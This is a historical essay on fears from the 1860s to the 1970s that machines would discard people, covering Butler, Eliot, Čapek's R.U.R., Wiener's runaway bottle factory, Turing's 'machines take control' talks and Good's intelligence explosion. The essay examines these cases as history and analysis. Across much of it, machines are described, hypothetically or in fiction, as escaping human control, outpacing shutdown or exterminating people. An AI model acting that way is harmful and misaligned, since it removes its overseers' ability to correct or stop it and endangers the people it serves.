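# Early fears that machines would find people expendable, and the dispute over whether those fears were overstated

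## What was the fear, and what kind of machine was it about?

Between the 1860s and the 1970s, a number of novelists, mathematicians and engineers argued that a machine able to think and maintain itself might see no reason to keep people. Nobody had built such a machine. The earliest version of the argument extrapolated from steam engines, and later versions from electronic computers. Critics, many of them computer researchers or manufacturers, mostly replied that a machine has no will of its own, or that the public had the wrong attitude to machines.

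The fear covered three different claims. One, deliberate disposal, was that machines would conclude they did not need people and would get rid of them. This happens in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers kill all but one human.

One fear was that a machine pursuing its assigned goal could ruin people as a side effect, without holding any view of them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

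Displacement by owners is the claim that employers or states with machines would treat people as unnecessary. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener expected automatic machinery to bring "an abrupt and final cessation of the demand" for purely repetitive factory labour. In that prediction, the employer judges the worker unnecessary, and the machine doesn't need to make any judgement.

The usual replies work against some of these fears but not others. The reply that a machine has no will, if true, answers the fear of deliberate disposal. It does not answer the fear of side effects, since the bottle factory has no will either and ruins its owner by doing exactly what its program specifies. The reply that you can always switch a machine off bears on both of these fears, but it does not help a dismissed worker, because the person who controls the switch is the one who wanted the machine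 running.

Deliberate disposal is also the most demanding of the three, because four things have to be true together:

1. Machines match people in the abilities that matter.
2. Machines stop depending on people for power, repair and the building of new machines.
3. Machines have purposes that people obstruct or do not serve.
4. People cannot stop them.

A sceptic needs to refute only one of these steps. The earliest of the main texts, *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), was a letter to The Press by Samuel Butler, a young Englishman in New Zealand. Butler granted that machines would become the superior race, but he thought that for the time being they would still need people. He therefore expected them to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs. The steps do depend on one another, though, since a machine that matches a good maintenance engineer is already some way towards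 looking after itself.

The third step covers two different cases. A machine has a reason to act against a person who obstructs its purpose. If he merely fails to serve that purpose, the machine has no reason to look after him, but the argument that it would dispose of him also requires that keeping him uses resources the machine could use elsewhere. The fourth step also has two versions. People might fail to stop a machine because it works too fast for them to see the trouble in time, which was Wiener's worry, or because it acts to prevent them.

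The other two claims require less. The bottle factory can ruin its owner even if it depends on him for all its power, as long as he notices the problem too late. Displacement requires only that machines match people at individual jobs, one at a time, at a price employers accept.

### The computers of 1945 to 1965

The first electronic computers came out of the Second World War, and the popular press of the late 1940s called them giant brains. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recalled work at Harvard, the Aberdeen Proving Ground and the University of Pennsylvania, where engineers were moving from mechanical to electrical parts, from counting in tens to counting in twos, and from machines that a person directed step by step to machines that ran by themselves. The machines did arithmetic, computing the paths of projectiles and doing calculations for the atomic bomb.

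*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, gave business readers a fair description of the computer. The machine held its data and its program, a list of instructions, in a memory. One kind of instruction, which engineers called a conditional transfer, sent the machine to one part of the program or another depending on the result so far. A payroll program, for instance, could compare a worker's hours with forty and jump to the overtime rule if they exceeded it. All of the computer's power to "choose" rested on such jumps. People commonly entered instructions and data on punched cards or tape, and somebody had to write each of the thousands of instructions in an ordinary program.

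American manufacturing had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004). By the mid-1960s, power companies, cement plants, car factories, food processing plants and paper mills were using them.

Only a handful of programs did anything that looked like thinking. In 1956 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon produced the Logic Theory Program, which proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, with at least one proof shorter than the printed one. Geoffrey Clarkson of M.I.T. wrote a program that predicted which shares, and how many, an investment trust officer would buy. A program named BASEBALL answered questions in English about American League teams. The Perceptron, a machine with adjustable connections modelled loosely on nerve cells, got better with practice at recognising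 letters and numbers.

A computer in California wrote grammatical but meaningless verse, as the head of the project admitted. Wiener credited the chess programs of 1960 with a fair amateur game, while Burck, four years later, rated them no higher than an advanced novice, though the two may have been describing the same level of play. Each of these programs could do only one job, so the checkers program could not have answered a question about baseball.

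In 1964 the first of the four steps was a long way off, and the second was further still. Burck pointed out that even the lowest species can live and reproduce without human instruction, which no computer could do. Nobody knew how far off a mechanical brain was, and some of the estimates in circulation were wrong. Burck repeated one that copying the brain, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, would cost more than $1 quintillion. But he also wrote that the brain has 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each, which would bring the cost to roughly $10.5 billion. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, his upper figure, it would be about $1 trillion. The estimate was therefore at least a million times too high, which made a mechanical brain look impossible to build.

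### Cybernetics, feedback and learning machines

The theory that made the fear respectable began in gunnery. Early in the war, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on predicting where an aeroplane would be by the time a shell reached it. They came to think that control in machines and in the nervous system was the same problem, and that the existing vocabulary favoured one side or the other. Wiener and his colleagues therefore named the whole field of control and communication, in machines or animals, "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman.

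The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, which means using information about the results of an action to correct the next one. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener explained it with a lift. If the outer door opened just because the lift had been ordered to that floor, a passenger could step into an empty shaft when the lift was delayed. The door's release has to depend on the lift actually being there.

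An anti-aircraft gun shows how feedback works. In cold weather the grease stiffens and the gun lags behind its ordered position. If *r* is the position ordered and *y* the position reached, the error is *e* = *r* − *y*. A feedback device measures *e* and gives the gun an extra push, stronger when the error is larger, so the gunner doesn't have to allow for the grease. If the push is too strong, the gun swings past the ordered position, the correction sends it too far back the other way, and the swings may grow until the mechanism is useless.

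Feedback let engineers speak of a machine's purpose without supposing it had a mind. In this sense, a machine has a purpose if it acts to reduce the difference between how things are and some set condition. "Behavior, Purpose, and Teleology", a 1943 paper by Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, described purpose in this way (teleology is the study of ends). Even a lift has a purpose by this standard, and nobody feared lifts. But the definition meant that the third step no longer depended on showing that machines could have feelings or wishes.

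In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener described learning as a higher-order form of feedback. In simple feedback, the results of past performance are used as numbers to correct the machine, but its method stays the same. If the results can change the method itself, the process may well be called learning. A gun that pushes harder when its grease is stiff uses simple feedback, but it would be learning if it collected statistics on how enemy pilots fly and then rewrote its own rule for aiming. Wiener knew of no gun that did this, but he thought engineers could build one.

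Arthur Samuel of I.B.M. did build something of the kind, for the game of checkers. Checkers offers around 10⁴⁰ lines of play, far too many for any computer to go through, so Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score. In outline the score was a weighted sum:

*S* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* is a feature of the board, such as the number of pieces on each side or their freedom to move, and each *w* sets how much that feature counts. The program chose the move with the highest score. Wiener observed that it was a learning machine only because it stopped playing from time to time and went over the record of its games, looking for the weights that would best separate the games it had won from those it had lost. Then it played on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat Samuel.

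In the 1950s and 1960s, "learning machine" meant a program that changed its own parameters after examining its results. Samuel chose his program's features and rules and decided what counted as winning, but he did not choose the final weights and could not have predicted them. Both sides of the dispute could therefore cite the program. Samuel held that it did only what he had shown it how to do, while Wiener held that it had escaped his effective control. Samuel was right about the goal, but Wiener has the stronger case about the play that beat Samuel.

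### The three fears in *Fortune*

Burck opened his article with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein, then reduced the worries of 1964 to three. Computers might raise unemployment beyond what the free-enterprise system could handle. They might become so intelligent that they left most people in a "humiliating and intolerably inferior role". And their neat, quick answers might tempt people to hand over decisions they ought to make themselves, including moral and social ones.

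The fear of unemployment fits loosely under displacement by owners. Burck treated joblessness as an economic problem, and he dismissed the fear because he expected computers to sustain growth. Displacement also concerns how employers and governments regard people they no longer need, which could remain a problem even if a country paid every idle worker a decent pension.

The fear of inferiority covers only the first step of deliberate disposal. Burck based it on computers' existing ability to learn to some extent, show narrowly purposeful behaviour, and sometimes act in ways the programmer did not expect. The worst outcome on his list is humiliation, and nobody is killed. The mathematician I. J. Good had already written in 1959 that handing all problems over to machines might end in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). *Fortune*'s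 list included neither outcome.

The fear that people would surrender decisions to computers comes closest to a fear of harm as a side effect. Burck took it largely from David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler, who gave the example of a computer that plots a new highway from the physical factors alone and so overlooks the ugliness it will create. They also worried about military systems that react so fast that the people nominally in charge have no time to judge, so the fourth step would happen without any resistance from the machine. The psychologist Ulric Neisser described the underlying problem, which is that we expect a human decision maker to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances, while a computer can deal only with those its programmer foresaw.

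Neither of Burck's replies is as strong as he thought. He argued that if computers ever did surpass human brainpower, the worry about surrendering decisions to them would be moot, because their judgments would be better too. That follows only if the smarter machine is also pursuing what its users want. A more capable bottle factory could simply make more bottles than its owner wants. Burck also argued that competition would punish any firm that let a computer do its thinking. This is reasonable for a firm with rivals, since bad decisions lose it money. But competition doesn't correct a missile system's mistakes, and on that subject Burck could report only that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed.

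### The main texts by date

- **1863:** Samuel Butler, *Darwin Among the Machines*, a newspaper letter signed "Cellarius".
- **1872:** Butler, *Erewhon*, the novel that took up the letter's argument as "The Book of the Machines".
- **1920:** Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921.
- **1948:** Norbert Wiener, *Cybernetics*.
- **1951:** Alan Turing, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk that ends with machines taking control.
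- **1960:** Wiener, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, in the journal *Science*.
- **1963:** Paul Armer, *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, a reply to the people who denied that machines could think.
- **1965:** I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.
- **1970:** Good, *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers*, which considers a world where people have become "redundant and ultimately extinct".

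## Why did writers before the computer think machines would discard people?

Most of them got the idea from Charles Darwin. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he explained how new species arise and old ones die out without anyone planning it. Offspring vary, some variants survive and breed better than others, and the survivors' traits build up over many generations. A few readers immediately wondered whether something other than animals and plants was changing in the same way.

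Samuel Butler got hold of Darwin's book soon after he reached New Zealand. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of these ideas, recounts that in late 1862 Butler published an anonymous dialogue in The Press in which one character defended Darwin's theory and the other attacked it. His "Darwin Among the Machines" followed in June 1863.

### Butler's argument

In his letter to The Press, Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. Applying Darwin's theory to them, he thought usefulness to people determined which variants survived, because people copy the machines that serve them well and stop making the others. His example was the watch, which descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive the clock to extinction.

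As this selection goes on, machines get better at regulating themselves, and more and more people spend their lives looking after them. Butler expected machines to eventually surpass people even in self-control, since they would have no greed, jealousy or ambition. But he based his hope of kind treatment on their need for people rather than on their good character. People would have to feed the machines, repair them and build new ones, so machines would look after people as farmers look after livestock. If every animal in Britain except man died, he wrote, the loss of human life would be fearful, and machines would be as badly off, or worse, without people.

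Butler thought machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce, and that people would give them that ability if they could, because it would be profitable. The self-interest that makes people useful to machines would therefore also lead people to make themselves unnecessary. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

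Nine years later, in the novel *Erewhon*, a traveller comes to a country whose people have destroyed their machinery, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it. The first of its three chapters, *The Book of the Machines*, is about consciousness. The treatise writer argues that if a potato shows some consciousness when it sends its shoots towards the light in a dark cellar, the better machines may already have the germ of it. If the potato has none, then people descended from things without consciousness, and conscious machines might descend from the ones we have now. He feared how fast machines were changing, not any machine that already existed.

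*The Machines*, the second chapter, takes up the obvious objection that machines must always remain servants because a machine that stops being useful goes out of production. The objection is a good one, since in Butler's own account people select the machines. The treatise writer answers that people can no longer choose freely. Without tools or the knowledge of how to make them, he argues, the human race would be extinct in six weeks. A manufacturer who neglects a better machine also loses to one who buys it. "They serve that they may rule," he writes, but his argument doesn't require machines to plan this. Each owner picks the machine that profits him, and together their choices make people dependent on machines, a result none of them chose. The argument shows why people might be unable to give machines up, but it does not show that machines would get rid of people.

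To those who replied that machines cannot breed, the treatise writer pointed out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee. He argued that clover still has a reproductive system, and that people might likewise be part of the reproductive system of machines. The comparison ignores that people, unlike bees, can decide to stop helping, as the Erewhonians do. His argument about fuel was stronger. A plough runs on food that a man or a horse has eaten, but a steam engine burns its own coal.

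In *The Machines—Concluded*, written about seventy years before anyone built an electronic computer, Butler answers the objection that an engine has no will. He replies that a man has none either. The engine driver works because his masters give him food and warmth, much as the engine works because the driver gives it coal and water, and if either supply fails the train stops.

Butler compares people to domestic animals again in the novel. In 1863 he made the comparison in his own voice, but here he gives it to complacent people whom the treatise writer despises. They see no cause to worry about man "so long as he continues to be in any way profitable to the machines". That confidence would fail if people stopped being useful, as horses later did. Once farmers had tractors, they kept far fewer horses, though nobody had anything against them.

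The treatise writer is horrified that anything should surpass his race at all, though he does not predict a massacre, and he asks for the destruction of three hundred years of improvements. Only one writer in Erewhon seriously answers him. That writer regards machines as extra limbs that people leave lying about the world, so that a spade lengthens the forearm and a train is a foot that five hundred passengers can own at once. His own fear is that machines will protect the weak from competition until the human body wastes away. The Erewhonians side with the treatise. After years of arguing over a mangle used by washerwomen, they destroy the inventions of the previous 271 years, and civil wars follow.

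### How far was Butler joking?

In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter he sent Darwin soon after his novel *Erewhon* came out, Butler called its theory that machines would take over "obviously absurd" and wrote that he had first developed it "for mere fun". In the novel he meant to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), Joseph Butler's defence of Christianity.

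Butler had a reason to play the theory down, because he was writing to apologise to Darwin, whom he admired, after some reviewers had taken the machine chapters as mockery of him. But he told the public much the same thing. In the *Preface to Second Edition* he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and hinted that the chapters were an example of the "specious misuse of analogy", without naming the book they were aimed at.

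Still, Butler spent a long time on this joke. He rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865, then reworked it for the novel. The *Preface to the Revised Edition* (1901) shows that he came to take seriously the rival writer's view that machines are limbs. A second article for The Press became the last part of the machine chapters, where that view appears. The view led Butler to the theory of his book *Life and Habit* (1877), and he believed that theory to be "quite sound".

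So Butler probably did not believe that machines would supplant people. That does not refute the argument, which Norbert Wiener later made in earnest, but it shows where Butler thought it was weak. The parts that rest on analogy, such as the clover and the watch's family tree, prove little. The claims that people could not survive the sudden loss of their machines and that competition keeps people buying better ones do not depend on analogy.

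### Eliot's machines without minds

George Eliot's *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879) presents a version of the fear that does not require machines to be conscious. An imaginary scholar talks with his friend Trost, who is sure that machinery will soon do all the unpleasant work. The scholar has seen a device at the Bank of England that weighs gold sovereigns one by one and pushes each to the right or left, and he wonders whether such machines will replace people altogether.

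Trost replies, as many engineers later did, that machines are slaves and extensions of the human body, that they need people to build and mind them, and that "When we cease, they cease." The scholar responds with Trost's own optimistic claim that better machines need less minding, and asks why they should not then end up feeding, repairing and reproducing themselves, whether by design or as a result nobody foresaw.

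From there his argument runs in this order:

1. Machines take over the work, starting with the lowest kinds.
2. People with nothing to do decline in body and mind, and their numbers fall.
3. Machines that can repair and reproduce themselves appear.
4. Natural selection removes the weaker race.

In the scholar's account, machines never want anything or form a view of people. He imagines a parliament of machines in which one member fires an electric current at another "entirely without animosity". He even considers consciousness a handicap, comparing it to a passenger that makes noise and does no work.

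The second step is the weak one. Eliot's scholar assumes that idle people would dwindle, but with plenty to eat they might have as many children as before. The fourth step does not follow either, because he never names anything that people and machines would compete for. Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, had a better candidate, fuel, in a talk he gave at Cambridge around 1867. Taylor and Dorin (2018) describe his imaginary machine in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a survey of this early writing. Its brain is a set of wheels joined by bands that tighten whenever two wheels turn together, so that it learns to associate one thing with another. It might also build others like itself, with small accidental differences, and those best at getting fuel would last longest. The talk was not published until 1994.

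Eliot ends by distancing herself from these ideas, as Butler did. The scholar tells Trost that they are floating in the air like germs, and adds, "Nobody really holds them."

### Successors between the wars

In the 1920s and 1930s, American pulp magazines brought the idea to a much larger audience. Taylor and Dorin, who searched mainly in English, found that the fear of machines displacing people was the most prominent theme in the writing they surveyed. But the stories differ a good deal over whether the machines do anything to cause the displacement.

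In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), machines stop needing people to service them, begin to design their own offspring, and take over as the next stage of evolution. Laurence Manning stayed closer to Butler in *The Call of the Mech-Men* (1933), where robots from another world, hidden underground on Earth, are amused that people think themselves the masters of their machines. "Machine gets fed and tended under that belief!" one of them remarks.

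In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), invaders from another solar system wipe out the human race. The machines are on the human side, and they survive by designing better and better successors to fight off the invaders. In Campbell's *The Machine* (1935), a human-like people rely on a thinking machine for all their needs, lose the ability to look after themselves and begin to worship it. The machine decides that it is harming them and leaves the planet. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) ends instead with the all-providing Machine breaking down, which leaves the people who depend on it helpless. The danger in the last two stories is the dependence that the treatise writer in *Erewhon* complained about, and neither machine tries to get rid of anyone.

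The crystallographer J. D. Bernal was the most serious scientific writer in the group. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) he imagined hollow globes in space that would each house twenty or thirty thousand people, repair themselves, build more globes, and compete for sunlight and asteroid material. He also expected people to replace more and more of their bodies with artificial parts. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end," he wrote. He expected these altered people to be humanity's successors, and to let artificial life evolve freely only in experiments. He thought humanity might split into two races, one taking the technical path and the other the natural one. Ordinary people would then have to live beside others who considered them obsolete, so the worry is about other people rather than machines.

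### *R.U.R.* and the robots' mistake

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, unlike in most of these stories, the machines decide to kill people and act on the decision. A factory grows the robots from artificial living matter, following a secret formula. In the 1923 English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, the general manager, Domin, explains their design to a visitor, Helena Glory. The engineer young Rossum had noticed that a man likes to feel happy, play the piano and go for walks, none of which helps him to weave or count, so he left out everything that did not contribute directly to work. Domin tells her that the best worker is the cheapest one.

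Ten years later there are millions of robots, and people have used them as soldiers as well as labourers. Helena, who wants them to be more like human beings, has persuaded Dr. Gall, the head of the physiological department, to secretly change the formula for a few hundred of them. The leaders of a revolt come from this group. The play attributes the revolt to the human qualities Gall added rather than to high intelligence, which Domin says the ordinary robots already have. The leaders then order the other robots to kill people, which suggests that most of the killers are obeying orders, as robots in the play have always done.

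The robots give their reasons in a manifesto, which Seton Hill University quotes in its summary of the play. It orders the robots of the world to exterminate the human race and adds, "Work must not cease!" Of the people at the factory, they spare only Alquist, the head of the works department, because he still works with his hands. The robots are applying the factory's own standard, since young Rossum had judged every human trait by whether it helped production.

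In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the robots spare only Alquist, who does not know the formula for making new robots. They kill the scientist who might have helped them. A robot lasts about twenty years at most, and in the epilogue Alquist, the last human being on Earth, struggles to reconstruct the formula while the robots wear out. By the robots' own standard the people in the offices and laboratories were useless, but the robots could not be replaced without what some of those people knew.

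The mistake was partly a matter of luck, however. Before the attack, Helena had burned the formula, hoping that ending robot production would halt the spreading collapse. Domin had meant to trade it for the lives of the people in the factory. If the formula had survived, the robots could have taken it by force, and they could probably have carried on without people, since they already did most of the production work. So Čapek shows one way machines could be wrong about whether they need people, but not that they would always be wrong. Joseph Kelleam used the same ending in *Rust* (1939), where robots that have outlived humanity try to build more of their kind and fail before they corrode.

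Taylor and Dorin point out that Čapek is the only writer in their survey who deals at any length with human control over how robots reproduce. Butler and Bernal seem to have thought that people could keep control only by giving up technical progress.

Čapek complained that critics had paid too much attention to the robots. Replying in *The Saturday Review* to a public discussion of the play in London, in which George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton had taken part, he wrote that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. The play supports this. In a scene reprinted in the online literary journal Blackbird (2022), set in the last hour before the robots break in, Domin insists that he wanted to free people from degrading labour. Alquist replies that the company's shareholders never dreamed of that, and that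 "their dividends are the ruin of mankind". By the time the robots find people useless and deliberately dispose of them, the owners have already arranged a world that has little use for people, and births have been falling everywhere.

### Which of these reasons need a conscious machine?

The argument from evolutionary succession does not assume that machines think or feel. Eliot's scholar and Marshall both describe succession without giving their machines any feelings, and Marshall observed that natural selection "involves only purely mechanical agencies". Succession needs machines that copy themselves with variations, and a shortage of something that both they and people use. None of the machines of 1863 or 1939 copied themselves, so the argument concerned a possibility. Saying that machines can't think or feel doesn't answer the argument, so a critic would do better to argue that people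 will go on deciding which machines get built.

Resentment of servitude seems to need a mind. Čapek's robots can resent their work only because Dr. Gall has secretly changed them. Before the revolt one of them, Radius, smashes the statues and pictures in Helena's drawing room and foams at the mouth. Resentment gives no reason to fear a machine like the steam engine, which nobody thought could suffer. The treatise writer in *Erewhon* could reply that a man's anger is just as mechanical as anything in an engine, but that shows only that a machine could be angry in principle. Somebody would still have to build one, deliberately or by accident.

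Contempt for idleness may require a mind, but sorting people into workers and non-workers requires only a test and the power to act on the result. The machine at the Bank of England, for example, pushes sovereigns aside without having a low opinion of them. In Čapek's play, the test came from young Rossum, who wanted cheap labour, and the robots applied it to everyone except themselves.

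## What did Turing and Good expect to happen to people?

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked together during the Second World War at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers used early computing machines against German ciphers. Good was Turing's chief statistician for much of the war. Both men expected machines to become more intelligent than people. They said much less about what the machines would then do to people, and later readers have disagreed about whether Turing was serious.

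### Turing's two talks of 1951

The BBC broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?* on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July. According to his mother, Turing did not listen the first time but found the courage to hear the repeat.

*Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951) mostly argued that a thinking machine was possible. A digital computer is universal: with enough storage and speed and the right program, it can imitate any machine that takes in data and prints out results. If a brain is a machine of that sort, a computer can imitate a brain. Turing admitted that a brain's behaviour might not be predictable by calculation, as the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued from quantum mechanics. He also thought that imitating a brain would take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and nobody knew how to write the program. He compared the programmer to someone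 on a desert island trying to write a treatise on family life on Mars, without enough paper or anything to put on it. Still, he thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell it from a man.

Turing discussed the consequences only near the end. He said a thinking machine might think better than people do. Even if people kept the upper hand "by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He added that pigs or rats could in theory supersede people too, but that nobody expected this for several million years. He thought the danger from machines was nearer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

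The other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, was for The '51 Society, a BBC programme made in Manchester in which a panel questioned a weekly guest. Turing asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. But machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

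In these passages Turing gives reasons why machines would get ahead of people, but he doesn't say why they would want to hurt people or what their "control" would consist of. His reference to *Erewhon* suggests that people would depend on machines, since the treatise writer in that novel thinks machines rule by being indispensable. Of the four steps that deliberate disposal requires, Turing asserted the first, that machines would match people. On the fourth, whether people could stop the machines, he told the BBC's listeners that people might still be able to switch them off, but told the Manchester panel that people should expect to lose control. He said nothing about the other two steps, that machines would maintain themselves and that they would have purposes people obstruct.

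The humiliation Turing described requires only that machines outthink people. People who lose every argument to a machine can feel humbled even if it always obeys them and they can switch it off whenever they like.

### Was Turing joking?

The panic he joked about was real. Oxford University Press's blog post *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* collects newspaper predictions from the late 1940s that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and that people would become "degenerate serfs". When engineers showed the public a pilot model of the ACE, a computer Turing had designed, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb.

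The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing was making fun of these fears. In 2015 remarks quoted in *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves 2023), she calls his response "gentle mockery", though with a "serious edge". The blog post argues more strongly for the same reading. It treats Turing's mention of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, a satire, as a sign that his words were ironic, and gives the pig and the rat as an example. But Turing cited Butler in a Manchester talk and brought up the pig and the rat in a BBC talk that did not mention Butler. The post also reports that Turing called the prospect "remote" but omits the rest of the sentence, in which he said that it was not astronomically remote and was "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

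Turing did have a mocking manner. In 1949, when a reporter from The Times asked about machines writing sonnets, he replied that another machine would appreciate a machine's sonnet better. But Denis Williams, who knew him at Cambridge, recalled that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled", so a joke is poor evidence that he didn't mean what he said. Jack Copeland, the editor of Turing's papers, dismissed the endings of both talks in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff", but he was judging how the idea sounded fifty years later, after many films and comics had used it.

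Bernardo Gonçalves, a historian of Turing's work, agrees that the remarks are ironic but thinks they were aimed at intellectuals who regarded thinking as their own property. The quarrel had begun in November 1946, when the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to The Times that computers could do only precisely what their operators told them to do. Turing answered in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He called the people who would plan the computer's work its masters, and predicted that a machine would eventually do their jobs too. He said the masters might refuse to allow this and protect themselves with excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish". In June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson publicly denied that a machine could equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of emotions it had felt.

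The quarrel also explains why Turing referred to Butler. Gonçalves (2024) recounts in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* that Turing's opponents were the first to invoke *Erewhon*, using it against him. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to The Times on 14 June 1949 urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme, and compared those who might need protection from hostile machines to Butler's Erewhonians. An editorial in the British Medical Journal mentioned the novel eleven days later. So when Turing told his listeners to expect what happens in *Erewhon*, he was accepting a comparison his critics had meant as a reproach.

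This reading fits the Manchester talk well, because Turing names intellectuals there and laughs at their fear for their jobs. It fits the BBC talk less well, because there he says that "we" should feel humbled "as a species", which includes more people than Hartree and Jefferson. Gonçalves goes further and suggests that Turing hoped his machines, each brought up by an individual owner, would spread power more evenly through society. There is little evidence for this. Max Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester, remembered him imagining proud owners who repeat the funny things their machines say, as parents do with children. But the Manchester talk ends with machines in control, which does not obviously describe a society where ordinary people have more power.

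Other readers take the remarks as a warning. The computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 2007 that "Turing was his own Mary Shelley", and Information Age, a technology magazine, prints the sentence about taking control beside an appeal to prepare for machines that nobody can unplug. One passage of the BBC talk supports this reading. Turing observed that speakers on this subject usually offer "a grain of comfort" by naming something no machine could ever do, such as writing good English. "I cannot offer any such comfort," he said, because he believed no such limits existed.

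People who give warnings usually recommend a precaution, but Turing recommended none. He raised the danger while explaining why many people oppose thinking machines "simply because they do not like the idea", an objection he classed as irrational. In a 1948 report he had already called the reluctance to admit rivals in intellectual power "purely emotional" and said it did not really need refuting. He closed the BBC talk by saying that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they themselves think. His wording fits someone who believed his forecast but did not share the alarm it caused, a position slightly different from all three readings.

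### Good's explosion

Good started from the same expectation and thought that a machine cleverer than people would design other machines. He set this out in a lecture for I.B.M. in June 1959, when he worked for the Royal Naval Scientific Service. The company issued the lecture as Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He expected that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

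On the same page, Good remarked that this might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the outcome depended on "how the problem is handled by the machines", and so the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". He went a step beyond Turing by making the fate of people depend on what the machines were trying to do. He offered no method for giving a machine such an aim.

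In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a book of speculations that he edited, Good (1962) described how the explosion might start. He proposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

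The best-known version is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He developed it from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and finished it in May 1964, according to a note that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, reproduces. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
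2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

The argument does not cover whether anybody can build the first ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's book about the future of artificial intelligence, quotes Good's reply. Good agreed that an ordinary intellect would not be worth the money, but thought it fairly probable that a machine costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He was again assuming that a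 large difference in ability needs only a small difference in equipment, as between an ordinary baby and the baby Newton. That may be true of babies, but nobody had yet built a machine even as intelligent as a lizard.

If such a machine exists, the third step nearly follows from its definition. But Good compares the machine with any one person, whereas a large team drawing on decades of earlier work would have designed it, so the machine would have to outperform that team to improve on its own design.

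The fourth step needs more than Good gave it. Suppose that the first redesign raises a machine's ability by an amount *g*, and that each later redesign gains *r* times as much as the one before. The total gain is then

*g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …)

If *r* is one half, the total never passes 2*g*, however many machines follow, but if *r* is 1 or more, it grows without limit. An explosion therefore depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. The fact that design is an intellectual activity does not settle that.

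Good acknowledged reasons for doubt. In 1962 he wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would be impossible to organise and so "mentally unbalanced", just as a business can be too large. He also granted that machines might have a ceiling and be no more than "fantastically useful" for tasks such as information retrieval, though he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. The book's editors added a note that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time. These doubts matter more for the speed of events than for people's position, because an ultraintelligent machine, if one existed, would already be more intelligent than people, and the explosion would only determine how much wider the gap became.

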